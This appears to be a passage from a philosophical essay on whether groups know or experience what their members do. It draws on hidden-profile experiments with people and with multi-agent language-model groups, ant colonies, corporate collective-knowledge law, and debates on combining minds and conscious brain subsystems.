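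Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion solves this problem. They had university students read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones. In some of these groups, the information was also slanted towards B, with each member reading all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Between them, the four members still had every fact about every candidate.

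When every member had read all the facts, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A, but only 18 per cent of 38 groups did when the facts were divided among members. In the groups slanted towards B, discussion reduced the share of members who preferred A from 25 to 20 per cent and raised support for B from 61 to 75 per cent. Stasser and Titus had warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked, so the groups did not fail simply because nobody had raised the possibility.

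Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If *n* people know a fact and each has an independent probability *r* of mentioning it, the probability that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. Stasser and Titus argue that members also tend to recall and mention facts that favour the candidate they already prefer. In the groups with divided information, members remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, although most of them had already read those points. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which they could have learned from each other.

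Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave two members information slanted towards B and two information slanted towards C. These groups did no better. Seven groups with divided information chose A, and all of them had at least two members who already preferred him.

The effect has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them. Groups also mentioned far more of the information members had in common than of the information only one member had.

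These failures don't seem to depend on members being indifferent or wanting different things. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members the same preferences and paid them for choosing well, and groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. More discussion would not always be enough either, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they have already formed. Experiments that isolated this tendency suggest that it would keep almost half of all groups from solving a hidden profile even if members shared every relevant fact. A fact can therefore fail to inform a group's decision because nobody mentions it, or because members hear it and give it too little weight.

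### The same test on language models

Groups of language models fail at hidden profiles too. In one task from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents must choose where to go in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The two facts about the river rule out the bridge only when combined, much as Ana's and Ben's facts together ground the parcel. The right answer is to take the driveway to North Hill.

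Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for those who had all the facts from the start. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 per cent.

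Li and colleagues then tried to find out where the information was getting lost. On a set of 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right only 3.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers added everything each agent knew to its opening message, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent, so the models could combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised accuracy only to 24.1 per cent, presumably because a summary can't include what nobody has said. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached only 46.7 per cent even when told to share all information. A short procedure worked better. It required each agent to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and it raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80 per cent.

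Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. It improved accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and each of the larger sizes had only five tasks, so the exact pattern is unreliable.

Newer models still have this problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested 12 models on the same tasks and reported an average accuracy of 26 per cent when agents spoke in a fixed order. They then added a controller that chooses what kind of contribution comes next, while a separate rule picks the speaker. The controller tracks how confident the agents are in each option, how much they disagree, and whether recent messages contain anything new, but it doesn't answer the question or supply evidence. If the agents are becoming confident without new evidence, it prompts for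 a challenge to the leading option. At other times it prompts whichever agent has spoken least for new facts. The best version averaged 83 per cent accuracy, 13 percentage points above the average for single agents that had all the facts and no discussion.

Babu and colleagues' system tests each possible intervention before choosing one, so it uses more computation than a fixed speaking order. The result is still relevant to the problem of a lead agent that can't tell what is missing from a subagent's summary. The controller can't see an agent's private facts either, but it can use disagreement and silence as evidence that an agent may have something to add. Removing the instruction that draws out agents who have said little reduced accuracy more than removing any other instruction.

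### Choosing without comparing

In a hidden profile, the group does well only if members hear each other's facts and put them together. Ant colonies can reach a good decision without any ant doing this. (Whether ants have experiences is more doubtful than whether nurses do, but they do have percepts and memories.)

Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt study *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant whose colonies move to a new nest when theirs is damaged. In *Groups Have a Larger Cognitive Capacity Than Individuals* (2012), they gave colonies and lone ants a choice of either two or eight possible nests, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants chose worse among eight nests than between two. Colonies handled eight nests much better than lone ants did. A lone ant had to visit many nests to cover the options, while each ant in a colony visited only a few and the colony as a whole covered them all.

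The colony's choice results from how the ants recruit each other. A scout that finds a site assesses it and leads a nestmate there if it is good enough. She starts recruiting sooner for a better site, so the number of ants there grows faster. When an ant meets enough others at a site, she stops leading nestmates one at a time and begins carrying them, which commits the colony to moving. The colony can therefore pick the better of two sites even if most of its ants have seen only one of them.

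In a 2013 study, Sasaki and Pratt gave ants a choice between two nests. Colonies did better than lone ants only when the difference between the nests was hard to detect. Recruitment amplifies small differences in quality, but it can also amplify an early mistake.

The scouts' assessments seem to influence the colony without being accessible to it. They determine where the colony goes but are available for little else, and no ant could reason from the comparison between two sites. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, borrow the term "liquid brains" for systems such as ant colonies, whose members move around and interact only briefly. They point out that individual ants or neurons aren't aware of what drives their own behaviour or each other's. Parts can therefore be ignorant of the whole, as well as the reverse.

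Groups of monkeys offer an intermediate case. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises work by Jessica Flack on how monkeys establish who would win a fight. Each monkey has seen only some of the group's fights. It visibly signals submission to those it judges to be dominant, and together these signals provide a more reliable estimate of dominance than any one monkey could make. The group can use this estimate to avoid fights that a monkey would lose, and to let a few clearly dominant individuals break up fights between others. But a monkey that sees another submit can learn only which one is dominant, not what happened in their earlier fights.

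### Does a company know the sum?

Courts sometimes have to decide what a company knew, because many offences require knowledge. American law starts from a 1909 Supreme Court ruling that attributes the knowledge and purposes of agents acting within their authority to their corporation. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers could avoid liability under this rule by dividing employees into separate units so that nobody knew enough to be guilty.

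LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a summary of a court case that tested the gap, describes a customer who withdrew large sums of cash on 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time he used several cheques that were individually under $10,000 but together came to more. The law required the bank to report cash transactions over $10,000, but the bank did not report these. On the prosecution's theory, an employee could know about the withdrawals but not about the duty to report them, while others at the bank knew about the duty. As with the parcel, one person knows *p*, another knows that *p* implies *q*, and perhaps nobody knows *q*.

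In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction after the trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge "is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Lawyers call this principle the collective-knowledge doctrine. Taken literally, it treats something very like distributed knowledge as knowledge, because it adds up what employees know whether or not anyone could have put the pieces together.

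To be guilty, the bank had to have known about its duty and also broken the law wilfully. According to LexPlug, the jury could base wilfulness on the employees' collective knowledge or on the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations. The second ground is quite different, because an indifferent bank may have no access to the fact that it should file a report, and it is then held liable for having arranged things so badly.

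Later courts have been wary of the doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of making false claims for public money. The jury had been allowed to pool what different employees knew to find that the company knew its claims were false. The appeals court in Washington rejected this, partly because the False Claims Act has its own definition of knowledge, which already covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in a securities case, *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), where it looked to the state of mind of the officials responsible for a statement instead of the collective knowledge of the company's staff. According to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), an article from the law firm Covington, the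 doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law.

Both sides have a reasonable case. A company can profit from keeping its employees ignorant unless the law has a doctrine like this, but the doctrine can also make a company guilty of knowing something that nobody knew and that no ordinary procedure would have brought to light. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, objects that the law uses the same doctrine for every corporation, although the practical and moral significance of corporate knowledge varies with a corporation's size and industry. He recommends that lawyers draw on social epistemology, which studies what it takes for groups to know things.

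For the question of access, the court's reason for attributing knowledge matters more than its verdict. A court that wants to discourage managers from keeping employees apart can hold that a bank knew something without finding that the bank could have used it. Evidence of access might show that a branch's records went to a compliance officer, that she could have matched them to the reporting rule, or that the bank had used similar records to file reports before.

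### Access and group experience

None of this evidence bears directly on whether a group feels anything. The experiments measure choices, and the courts ask what a company could be blamed for. One can explain each result by describing what the members perceived, what they passed on, and how the group reached its decision, without mentioning an experience that belongs to the group.

Groups of people and groups of language models both did much worse when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them, and discussion closed only part of the gap. People are conscious, but it is disputed whether language models are. If the same pattern can arise whether or not the members have experiences, it is poor evidence that the group has experiences of its own.

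A group might have experiences even if we can explain much of what it does by describing its members and their communication, since a person has experiences even though we could explain much of what she does by describing her neurons and the signals between them. A functionalist who thinks that experience is some form of access might even expect a group to have experiences if enough information were available across it in the right way. Christian List defends the view that groups can be agents, but in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) he argues that they probably lack phenomenal experience, partly because information is much less integrated across a group than within a single brain. His argument depends on a contested theory of consciousness, so observing how groups make decisions can't settle it.

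## Does a whole have the experiences of its parts?

List's argument concerns experiences that a group would have to generate for itself. A group might also come by experiences more cheaply, simply because its members have them. Someone who scratches the roof of a car has scratched the car. If a packer has a headache and the packer is part of a firm, perhaps the firm has a headache too. That sounds absurd, but if it is right, a short argument seems to show that a composite agent can never be unaware of what its components feel:

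1. A whole has every experience that any of its parts has.
2. A subject is aware of every experience it has.
3. So a whole is aware of every experience that any of its parts has.

The conclusion follows if "aware" means the same thing throughout, so anyone who thinks the firm can be unaware of the headache has to reject one of the premises.

The first premise is the claim of inheritance, which Luke Roelofs has done the most to defend. In a review of Roelofs's book *Combining Minds*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2021) distinguishes two senses of "the same". Two people might take the same car to work because each owns a 2009 Honda Accord, or because they share a lift. Inheritance requires the second sense, in which the part and the whole share one headache rather than having two that feel alike.

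Most of the debate comes from panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have experiences. Many panpsychists hope to explain human consciousness by the consciousness of particles, so they must explain how small subjects could make up a large one. This is called the subject combination problem. But Roelofs (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Combining Minds*, points out that people who reject panpsychism face similar questions about a brain and its hemispheres, or a social group and its members. The subject combination problem is also harder than explaining how experiences combine within one person. My total experience includes a visual experience, but nobody supposes that a second subject in me has only the visual part.

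### Twelve men and a sentence

The best-known objection comes from the American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He was attacking the theory that complex mental states consist of simpler ones added together. James imagined twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. He argued that however hard each man thinks of his word, and whether the men stand in a row or are jammed together, neither any one of them nor the group will be thinking the whole sentence.

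The men could tell each other their words, just as Ana could tell Ben about the batteries, and then each man might think the whole sentence. But this would give each man a new thought without turning the twelve original thoughts into one. James made the same point about a hundred feelings packed together. If a consciousness of the group appeared, it would be a 101st feeling. The hundred might trigger it by some law of nature, but it would not consist of them.

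So James denied only that a whole's experiences could be those of its parts, not that it could have experiences. His first reason was that things combine only by acting on something else, as muscle fibres do when they pull on a shared tendon. Feelings would likewise need something to act on, and its response would be a new feeling. His second reason was that "the essence of feeling is to be felt". A cloud can look smooth but be a mass of droplets, because its appearance can differ from what it is. James thought that a feeling has no such hidden nature, so a feeling of blueness can't be ten thousand smaller feelings that are nothing like blueness.

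James's example of the twelve men is weaker evidence against inheritance than it seems. Inheritance implies that the group has each of the twelve thoughts, but not that it has a thirteenth thought of the whole sentence. The example also shows only that standing close together isn't enough to produce a combined thought, just as a heap of disconnected neurons wouldn't think. James's claim about the nature of feeling is a stronger objection, because if a whole's experience feels nothing like its parts' experiences, it is hard to see how it could consist of them.

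James also considered a theory on which the person is in effect a top controller. On this theory, each brain cell has its own consciousness, which no other cell knows about. One "pontifical" cell receives the effects of all the others, and our consciousness belongs to that cell. A person would then be unaware of the feelings of nearly all her brain cells, although their activity would shape what she felt. James found the theory free of contradiction but implausible, because no brain cell stands above the others in this way. A cell also consists of molecules, so the question of how parts combine would arise again within the cell.

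### Why James changed his mind

Nineteen years later, James accepted that consciousness can compound. In *The Compounding of Consciousness*, a lecture in *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), he restated his old view using the alphabet. On that view, twenty-six awarenesses of single letters do not add up to an awareness of the whole alphabet, which is a twenty-seventh fact that replaces them. He still could not find a flaw in this reasoning, but he now found its consequences almost intolerable, because it broke the world into separate experiences with nothing in common, even when a wider experience took in exactly what a narrower one had.

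William James thought he had three options. He could bring back souls to combine experiences, give up the "logic of identity", under which many experiences cannot also be one, or conclude that life is irrational. He thought souls explained nothing. In his view, saying that a soul combines our sensations was like explaining why a man has lived for eighty years by calling him an octogenarian. So he gave up the logic, and credited the French philosopher Henri Bergson with giving him the confidence to do it.

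James blamed the old difficulty on the misuse of definitions. We define your experience and mine as not conscious of each other, and then conclude that no wider experience could include both. By the same reasoning, he said, someone we have defined as a horseman could never go on foot. In a passage included in *Introduction to William James*, he compares experience to a log that several men carry in overlapping shifts, so that at least one stays on whenever the carriers change. "All real units of experience overlap," he writes. But the log illustrates how one moment of experience runs into the next, which is no evidence that a packer's headache overlaps with anything in a firm.

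Few philosophers would give up ordinary logic, as James did, to keep the view that consciousness can be compounded. Anyone who wants to keep both has to show that the arguments against compounding contain a mistake.

### Red without blue

Sam Coleman has given a sharper argument against combining subjects, which Roelofs (2016) quotes at length in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects* in order to answer it. In Coleman's example, one subject sees only red, another sees only blue, and together they make up a whole that sees both. The first subject's point of view is of red *and nothing else*, and the second's is of blue and nothing else. If the whole had both points of view, it would have to experience red to the exclusion of every other colour and also blue to the exclusion of every other colour, which no subject could do at once. "Experience excludes, as well as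 includes," Coleman writes. He allows that subjects might share the colour itself, perhaps by telepathy, but not the point of view from which there is only that colour.

The philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile had made a related argument, and Roelofs reconstructs both arguments from two assumptions. The first is that how an experience feels depends partly on which other experiences it is unified with. Two experiences are unified when there is something it is like to have them together, as when someone tastes coffee while listening to the radio. The second assumption is that an experience could not feel different and still be the same experience. Suppose that a part and a whole share an experience of red, which is unified with an experience of blue that only the whole has.

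1. For the whole, how the red feels depends partly on the blue.
2. The part has no experience of blue, so for the part, how the red feels does not depend on the blue.
3. So the same experience feels one way to the whole and another way to the part.
4. By the second assumption, that is impossible.

Roelofs rejects step 2. The first assumption concerns which experiences the red is *unified with*, not which experiences the part *has*. If the red is unified with the blue, the blue affects how the red feels to everyone who has it, including the part. The part doesn't experience blue, but it doesn't follow that it experiences red *as excluding* blue. A whole can also have something that one of its parts lacks, just as a house can contain asbestos even if one of its rooms doesn't.

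I think this answers the argument as stated, but it requires accepting that joining the whole changes the parts. A subject who saw pure red in isolation would see a subtly different red once her experience was unified with someone else's. Coleman considers this possibility and replies that there would still be three experiencings, and that we can't imagine one of them comprising the other two. Roelofs accepts that there would be three but can't find an argument in the second claim. Coleman is still right that a whole can't inherit a part's experience of being cut off from the other parts. A composite agent could therefore share what its components feel and still miss what it would be like to be one of them on its own.

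### One headache, two owners

Another objection is that experiences are private. If the packer's headache belongs only to her, and only she can know it directly, the firm can't have inherited it.

Roelofs answers by turning the strict and loose readings of "nobody else" into exact claims:

- *Strong exclusivity.* One experience cannot belong to two distinct subjects.
- *Weak exclusivity.* One experience cannot belong to two discrete subjects, meaning subjects that have no part in common and neither of which is part of the other.

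There are matching strong and weak claims about privacy, which concern who can know an experience directly. Inheritance contradicts both strong claims but neither weak one, because a whole is distinct from its parts but not discrete from them, since it overlaps them.

The usual reason for accepting the strong version is that an experience is an instance of a property, and we count such instances by property, object and time, so two subjects must have two experiences. Roelofs replies that this way of counting fails whenever objects overlap. When my liver metabolises alcohol, so do I, but there is only one process. If my head, my torso and each of my four limbs weigh 10 kilograms, I weigh 60, and adding my weight to theirs would wrongly give 120. So the rule needs an exception for parts and wholes, and that exception might cover experiences.

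The other reason is that experience seems private in a way that physical facts are not. Weak privacy preserves that contrast, because anyone can weigh a stone but only subjects directly involved in an experience could know it directly, even if there are sometimes two of them. Schwitzgebel finds this plausible. He suggests that strong privacy is compelling when we think of separate people, but much less so when we think of subjects who share part of a brain.

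All of this shows at most that a whole *could* share an experience with its part. A whole can lack many of the properties its parts have. A wall built from small bricks may not be small, and a firm with a pregnant employee is not pregnant. In *Putting our minds together*, the abstract of a conference talk, Donnchadh O Conaill objects to inheritance on these grounds. If one violinist is in Lisbon, her orchestra is partly in Lisbon, but only in the sense that it has a member there. In the same way, a firm may "partly" have a headache, but only in the sense that it has a member with a headache. It doesn't follow that there is anything it is like to be the firm.

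This seems to me the most serious objection to unrestricted inheritance, because examples such as weight and scratches show only that some properties pass to the whole, not that experience does. Roelofs offers panpsychists an account on which experience combines roughly as mass does. Schwitzgebel illustrates it with a person of 70 kilograms, whose brain weighs 1.5 kilograms and whose electrons each weigh about 9 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms. Every level has its own mass, and none excludes the others. On this account, every possible combination of things is a subject of experience, though most such subjects have no intelligence or self-knowledge. The firm would have the packer's headache, but so would any other collection that includes the packer, such as the packer and Jupiter.

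Someone who thinks a subject must be organised in some way can instead accept a conditional version, on which a whole inherits its parts' experiences only when the parts stand in the right functional relations. According to Schwitzgebel, a loosely organised whole such as a company or nation would then either fall below the required level of organisation and have no experience, or have highly indeterminate experience, because the conflicting experiences of many people blend together with little coordination.

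Joanna Leidenhag (2022), also reviewing *Combining Minds*, counts four theories of combination in the book: one for panpsychists, one for functionalists, one for people who are both, and one about persons in a psychological sense, who might fuse if each came to experience the other's will as an extension of her own. She judges that the book succeeds in its aim of showing several consistent and plausible ways in which minds might combine. This is a weaker result than showing that any firm, brain or robot has inherited an experience. Schwitzgebel finds panpsychism too bizarre to accept without an airtight proof, but he gives it a little credence because he thinks every well-developed theory of consciousness has bizarre consequences.

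### What could join the parts

Inheritance by itself would give a firm only a jumble of experiences, such as one person's headache and another's boredom. For the firm to have a single experience that includes many others, as a human being does, the experiences of different people would have to be unified with each other, and there is an argument that this is impossible.

Suppose Ana's taste of coffee is unified with Ben's hearing of the radio. Then a larger experience includes both. Every experience has a subject, and whoever has the larger experience also has the taste and the sound. But if an experience can belong to only one subject, that subject is both Ana and Ben. It follows that Ana is Ben, which is false.

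Roelofs replies that only strong exclusivity leads to this result. On the weak version, the larger experience can belong to a third subject that has Ana and Ben as parts. Ana and Ben would still be two people, each with only one of the two experiences. But if radio transmitters in their brains did unify some of their experiences, the pair, or a larger group containing them, would have to be a conscious subject. Roelofs suggests that a social group might have unified consciousness exactly when its members' experiences are unified in this way.

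Roelofs uses the example of looking at a coffee cup to describe what it would be like for Ana to have an experience unified with one she doesn't have. We see only the front of the cup, but we see it *as* the front of something that also has a back. We can also see anger in someone's face while recognising that it is not ours. Ana would experience her own taste of coffee as one side of something whose other side was hidden from her. The nearest familiar case may be a parent or teacher whose opinions come to mind unbidden whenever we think about something. But that is a simulation in our own heads, and it could continue after the other person died. Real unity would depend on information flowing from what the other person is experiencing now.

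If this description is right, ordinary colleagues' experiences don't seem to be unified with one another. The packer can guess that the driver is bored, but she doesn't experience his boredom as the hidden side of her headache. So even if the firm has both experiences, there is little reason to think it has them together.

Other panpsychists have tried to solve the combination problem by positing a special relation between subjects. They are responding to the argument that, for any group of subjects, we can conceive of just those subjects existing without any further subject. If what we can conceive in this way is also possible, the existence of the parts does not explain why there is a conscious whole. Philip Goff replies that bricks don't make a wall just by existing either. They have to be arranged in the right way, and subjects might stand in some relation that makes a further subject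 unavoidable. He calls it *phenomenal bonding*. He admits that we have no positive idea of what this relation is, but says we should expect this, since each of us can introspect only one subject.

Siddharth (2021), in *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, objects that this assumes what Goff needs to prove. If two cubes, each with a volume of 1 unit, touch without overlapping, their total volume is 2 units. Someone could posit a relation of "volume contraction" that makes the total 1.5, and add that we can't understand this relation because it is a brute fact. Nobody should accept this relation, and Siddharth thinks phenomenal bonding is no better.

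Gregory Miller claims that we do have a positive idea of bonding. When we watch a bird and hear it sing, the sight and the sound form one experience, and we know what it is like for them to be joined. He proposes extending this idea by analogy to a relation between subjects, just as we extend "earlier than" from the minutes we live through to the history of the cosmos. Siddharth replies that the familiar relation joins the experiences of one subject, while bonding has to join subjects themselves, which are a different kind of thing. One could also use analogy to justify volume contraction. We understand why two *overlapping* cubes take up less than 2 units, but this doesn't help us understand how cubes that merely touch could do so.

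The comparison with cubes is fair only if combining subjects leads to a contradiction, as volume contraction does. Siddharth derives the contradiction from two claims, that subjects' experiences are private and that subjects are indivisible. On Roelofs's weak privacy, the first claim no longer produces a contradiction. Ana and Ben share experiences only with wholes they are part of, not with each other, which is more like overlapping cubes. Indivisibility still does, but a critic who simply asserts that subjects have no subjects as parts is also assuming what needs to be proved. Siddharth advises panpsychists to say that small subjects give rise to a new subject instead of composing one. That returns them to something like James's 101st feeling, which belongs to the whole and to none of the parts.

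### Having an experience without noticing it

The second premise of the original argument was that a subject is aware of every experience it has. This is trivially true if being aware of an experience just means that there is something it is like for you to have it. But people who say that a firm is unaware of a headache usually mean that the firm doesn't notice it and can't pick it out or think about it. In that sense, the premise is doubtful even for a single person.

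The refrigerator hum is one possible counterexample. James gave another in *The Compounding of Consciousness*, when he told his audience that they were perhaps not attending to the feel of their clothes while they listened to him. He said the sensation was probably there all along, because a shift of attention brings it in at once. His earlier book has an example from speech. English speakers easily distinguish B from P, but few notice that B adds a sound from the larynx until someone tells them. They seem to use the sound to tell the letters apart without singling it out.

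However, in 1890 James denied that attention reveals an experience we already had. He argued that when someone first picks out the sound from the larynx, she has a new experience of B rather than a clearer version of the old one. He made a similar argument about the taste of lemonade, which his students insisted consists of the taste of lemon and the taste of sugar. James answered that although the drink contains both lemon and sugar, its taste is a third taste that resembles theirs without containing them.

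Even on James's account, having an experience is different from knowing about it. When someone realises that he has been in love for several weeks, he is naming a state that was fully conscious the whole time. James denied only that the earlier state was an unconscious version of the later insight. So the strong reading of the second premise fails on his view too.

Blended tastes are harder to interpret. If the lemon and sugar tastes are both present in the taste of lemonade, then a drinker can have two experiences without being able to tell them apart. If James is right, she has only one experience. Training her palate to pick out the lemon wouldn't settle the matter, because she might be noticing a taste that was always there or having a new experience.

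The same uncertainty affects one of Roelofs's explanations of why we don't notice the experiences of our parts. If panpsychism and inheritance are both true, you have the experiences of the skin cells in your knee, but you have presumably never noticed one. Schwitzgebel reports two explanations from Roelofs's book. These experiences may contribute only "confusedly" to the whole, because they blend with so many others, and our brains may lack the organisation that precise introspection would need. The first explanation treats a whole's experience much as the students treated the taste of lemonade, as a combination of its parts' experiences. If James was right about lemonade, the blend is a new experience and the whole has not inherited the experiences of its parts.

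Leibniz had used a similar idea to argue that we have perceptions too small to notice. He said that since we hear the roar of the sea, we must perceive the sound of each wave a little, because a hundred thousand nothings can't add up to something. James replied that a pound weight can tip a balance that an ounce doesn't move. Each ounce in the pound contributes, but it doesn't follow that each moves the balance a little by itself. Likewise, a part's activity can contribute to what a whole feels even if the whole doesn't share any of the part's feelings.

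The second explanation applies directly to layered agents and doesn't depend on blending. To notice an experience, an agent needs some mechanism that carries information about it to whatever directs the agent's attention or produces its reports. Suppose again that a slip is unpleasant for the robot's leg controller. If inheritance is true, the physical robot has that unpleasant experience too. But the robot uses its planner to choose routes and answer questions, and the leg controller sends the planner no information about the slip. The robot would then have an unpleasant experience that it could neither notice nor report.

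A functionalist might reject this description. Leidenhag lists several ways a mind can be unified. It has access unity if it can call up its various beliefs, perceptions and feelings as its own, and phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have its experiences together. She says the crucial question is how the different kinds of unity relate. Panpsychists like Roelofs treat phenomenal unity as basic, so it can be present without access. Pure functionalists explain it by the other kinds of unity. If access is part of what makes an experience belong to a unified mind, the robot can't have the slip as part of its unified experience without having access to it.

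Inattention can also explain why the parts, rather than the whole, are ignorant. The American philosopher Josiah Royce believed that all our minds are parts of one absolute mind that knows everything. According to *The Compounding of Consciousness*, he thought we are ignorant of each other because we fail to attend to what the larger mind attends to. So even if a whole inherits its parts' experiences, that doesn't settle whether the whole or the parts are ignorant.

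### What each view implies

| View | Can a whole be unaware of what its parts experience? |
|---|---|
| James in 1890 | Yes. The parts' experiences are never its own, although it may learn about them. |
| James in 1909 | Yes, through inattention, but its experience can include theirs. |
| Coleman | Yes. It may share the qualities they experience but never their separate points of view. |
| O Conaill | Yes. Having a part with an experience is not the same as having the experience. |
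| Siddharth | Yes. Subjects can't compose a further subject, though they might give rise to one with its own experiences. |
| Unrestricted inheritance | It has all their experiences, but it may notice almost none of them. |
| Conditional inheritance | Yes, if it lacks the right organisation. If it has that organisation, it shares their experiences but may still not tell them apart. |

A whole that shared and noticed a part's experience might still not know that the part had it. Suppose the firm inherited the packer's headache and could attend to it. How a headache feels doesn't reveal how many subjects have it, so the firm could reasonably assume that it alone had the headache, much as a person with a headache doesn't wonder whether some region of her brain has it too. To learn that the packer also had it, the firm would need other evidence, such as the form the packer filled in.

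## Could parts of a conscious whole be conscious without its knowledge?

A region of a person's brain might have experiences of its own even if she never wonders about it. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examine the hypothesis that this happens. It says that brains have subsystems with phenomenally conscious states, and that these states are not accessible to the subject who tells other people about her experiences. They set out an argument for the hypothesis, although they end up thinking it very improbable:

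1. Some subsystems of the brain would be conscious in isolation.
2. Any subsystem that would be conscious in isolation remains conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
3. So the brain has some conscious subsystems.

The conclusion is weaker than the hypothesis because it doesn't say that the person lacks access to these experiences. That claim is easy to add, since nobody can report what it is like to be their own visual cortex. It is harder to say whose experiences they would be. Fischer and colleagues assume that experiences belong to different subjects if they are not integrated with or accessible to one another, but they note that this is controversial. Someone who believes in inheritance would say that the person also has the subsystem's experiences and merely can't notice them.

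### Would any part be conscious by itself?

One case for the first premise starts from global workspace theory, developed by the psychologist Bernard Baars. On this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously and in fairly fixed ways. They compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's content to the others. A mental state is conscious when the workspace broadcasts its content. The state then has what the philosopher Josh Weisberg calls "promiscuous accessibility" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2017, *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a survey for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project).

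Suppose someone at a party is listening to one conversation and ignoring another when she hears her own name in the ignored one. Some process must have been handling the ignored voices to pick out the name, but until then its output made little difference to the rest of her mind. Once the workspace broadcasts the name, she can turn round, remember it and ask what people were saying about her.

St. Jules points out that a subsystem has subsystems too. Suppose that one part of the visual system detects an edge and sends this result to the parts that handle colour, motion and depth, while nothing outside the visual system receives it. This broadcast is local within the brain but global within the visual system. The theory therefore seems to imply that the visual system is conscious of the edge, unless there is something special about broadcasting to all of a brain's subsystems rather than some.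 St. Jules makes the same point about recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to signals that loop back to earlier stages of processing, and integrated information theory, which ties it to how much information a system integrates. He argues that both imply that many very simple systems would be conscious in isolation, at least once we drop assumptions whose only purpose is to block this result.

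Carl Shulman makes a second case by comparing brain regions with insects. Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Shulman argues that human brains contain many subsystems that are at least as complex as an insect's brain and more capable. So anyone who thinks insects might be conscious should give some credence to the first premise.

In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs mentions a more familiar candidate, the cerebral hemisphere, and accepts that each hemisphere has some capacity for consciousness without the other. This case doesn't rely on a comparison with insects, but it supports much less. A brain has only two hemispheres, and their capacity for consciousness gives little reason to think that a cluster of 10,000 neurons is conscious.

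### What the theories were built to predict

Fischer and colleagues reply that people who argue from theories of consciousness often confuse two kinds of theory. Some theories are meant to identify neural correlates, which are conditions in the brain that reliably accompany experience. Since researchers can't observe anyone else's experience, they mostly look for conditions that accompany *reports* of experience. Other theories are meant to explain why any physical process comes with experience at all.

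Suppose researchers find that some property X is present in people's brains when they report seeing a flash and absent when they don't. This finding concerns people who can report, and the hidden subsystems can't. It therefore doesn't justify inferring that all brains with X are conscious, and then that a subsystem with X must be conscious too. Fischer and colleagues illustrate the mistake in this inference with an electron, which influences other particles that influence it in return. One could describe this as recurrent processing, but nobody has found that it accompanies reports of experience.

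Some researchers intend their theories as explanations, and in that case the inference to subsystems is legitimate. But such a theory goes well beyond the evidence from reports, so Fischer and colleagues think it deserves much less credence. The first premise is therefore either unsupported or supported only by a doubtful theory.

This reply removes a reason to believe in conscious subsystems but gives no reason to deny them. If evidence from reports can't show that local broadcasts are conscious, it can't show that they are unconscious either. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the difference between local and global broadcasting may affect only what we can confirm, not what consciousness requires.

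Their other reply does count against the premise. According to standard functionalism, a state is conscious because it has the right relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour, not because the system has enough processing power. Evolution shaped a fruit fly's 200,000 or so neurons to keep the fly alive and help it reproduce, but it shaped a group of that size in a human brain to make a small contribution to what a person does. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that group also had the organisation that makes a fly conscious, if a fly is conscious.

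Fischer and colleagues add that consciousness may require functions that bring many kinds of information together, such as selective attention. A brain is unlikely to perform these thousands of times at once. Its extra neurons have more plausible uses, such as sharper perception and finer distinctions between categories. Even if many subsystems had every necessary function, those functions would still have to fit together in the right way within each subsystem.

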